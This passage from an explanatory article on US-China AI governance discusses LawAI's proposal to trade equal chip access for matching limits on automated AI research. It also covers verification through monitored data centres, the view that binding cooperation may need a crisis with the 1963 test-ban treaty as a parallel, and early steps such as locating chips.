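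### Offering China chips in exchange for a slowdown

Amodei wants to negotiate safety limits with China while keeping American export controls on chips. LawAI argues that these aims conflict. China has far fewer chips than the United States, and its best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, perhaps by using AI to search for them. If it agreed to limit automated research while the export controls stayed in place, it would give up that chance and stay behind permanently, so it would be better off with no deal.

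LawAI therefore proposes offering China equal access to the world's chips if it accepts the same limits as the United States. American and Soviet negotiators similarly agreed on roughly equal numbers of warheads during the Cold War, so that neither side had to accept the other's dominance. Until there is a deal, the United States would keep its export controls as leverage.

The reasoning about China's incentives is convincing, but China could resume forbidden research within a day, while the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. The United States could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in instalments and only to monitored data centres. That would also help with verification, because inspectors would know from the start where the new chips were, although it would not help with Chinese chips they had not found.

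### Waiting for a crisis

Neither government is close to accepting such terms. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he did not want to take part in international AI regulation, and his talks with Xi have produced no binding limits. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, thinks binding cooperation may have to wait for a crisis.

Nuclear history gives this view some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow the following June, and helped create the will for the treaty signed that August to restrict nuclear tests. The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to verify a ban.

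A government that expects to act only after a crisis has a lot to prepare beforehand. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stronger restrictions as political support grows. Governments could start locating chips and testing tamper-resistant hardware now, without agreeing on a cap. If they wait, there will be more chips to find, and the same number of chips will be able to train a more capable model.
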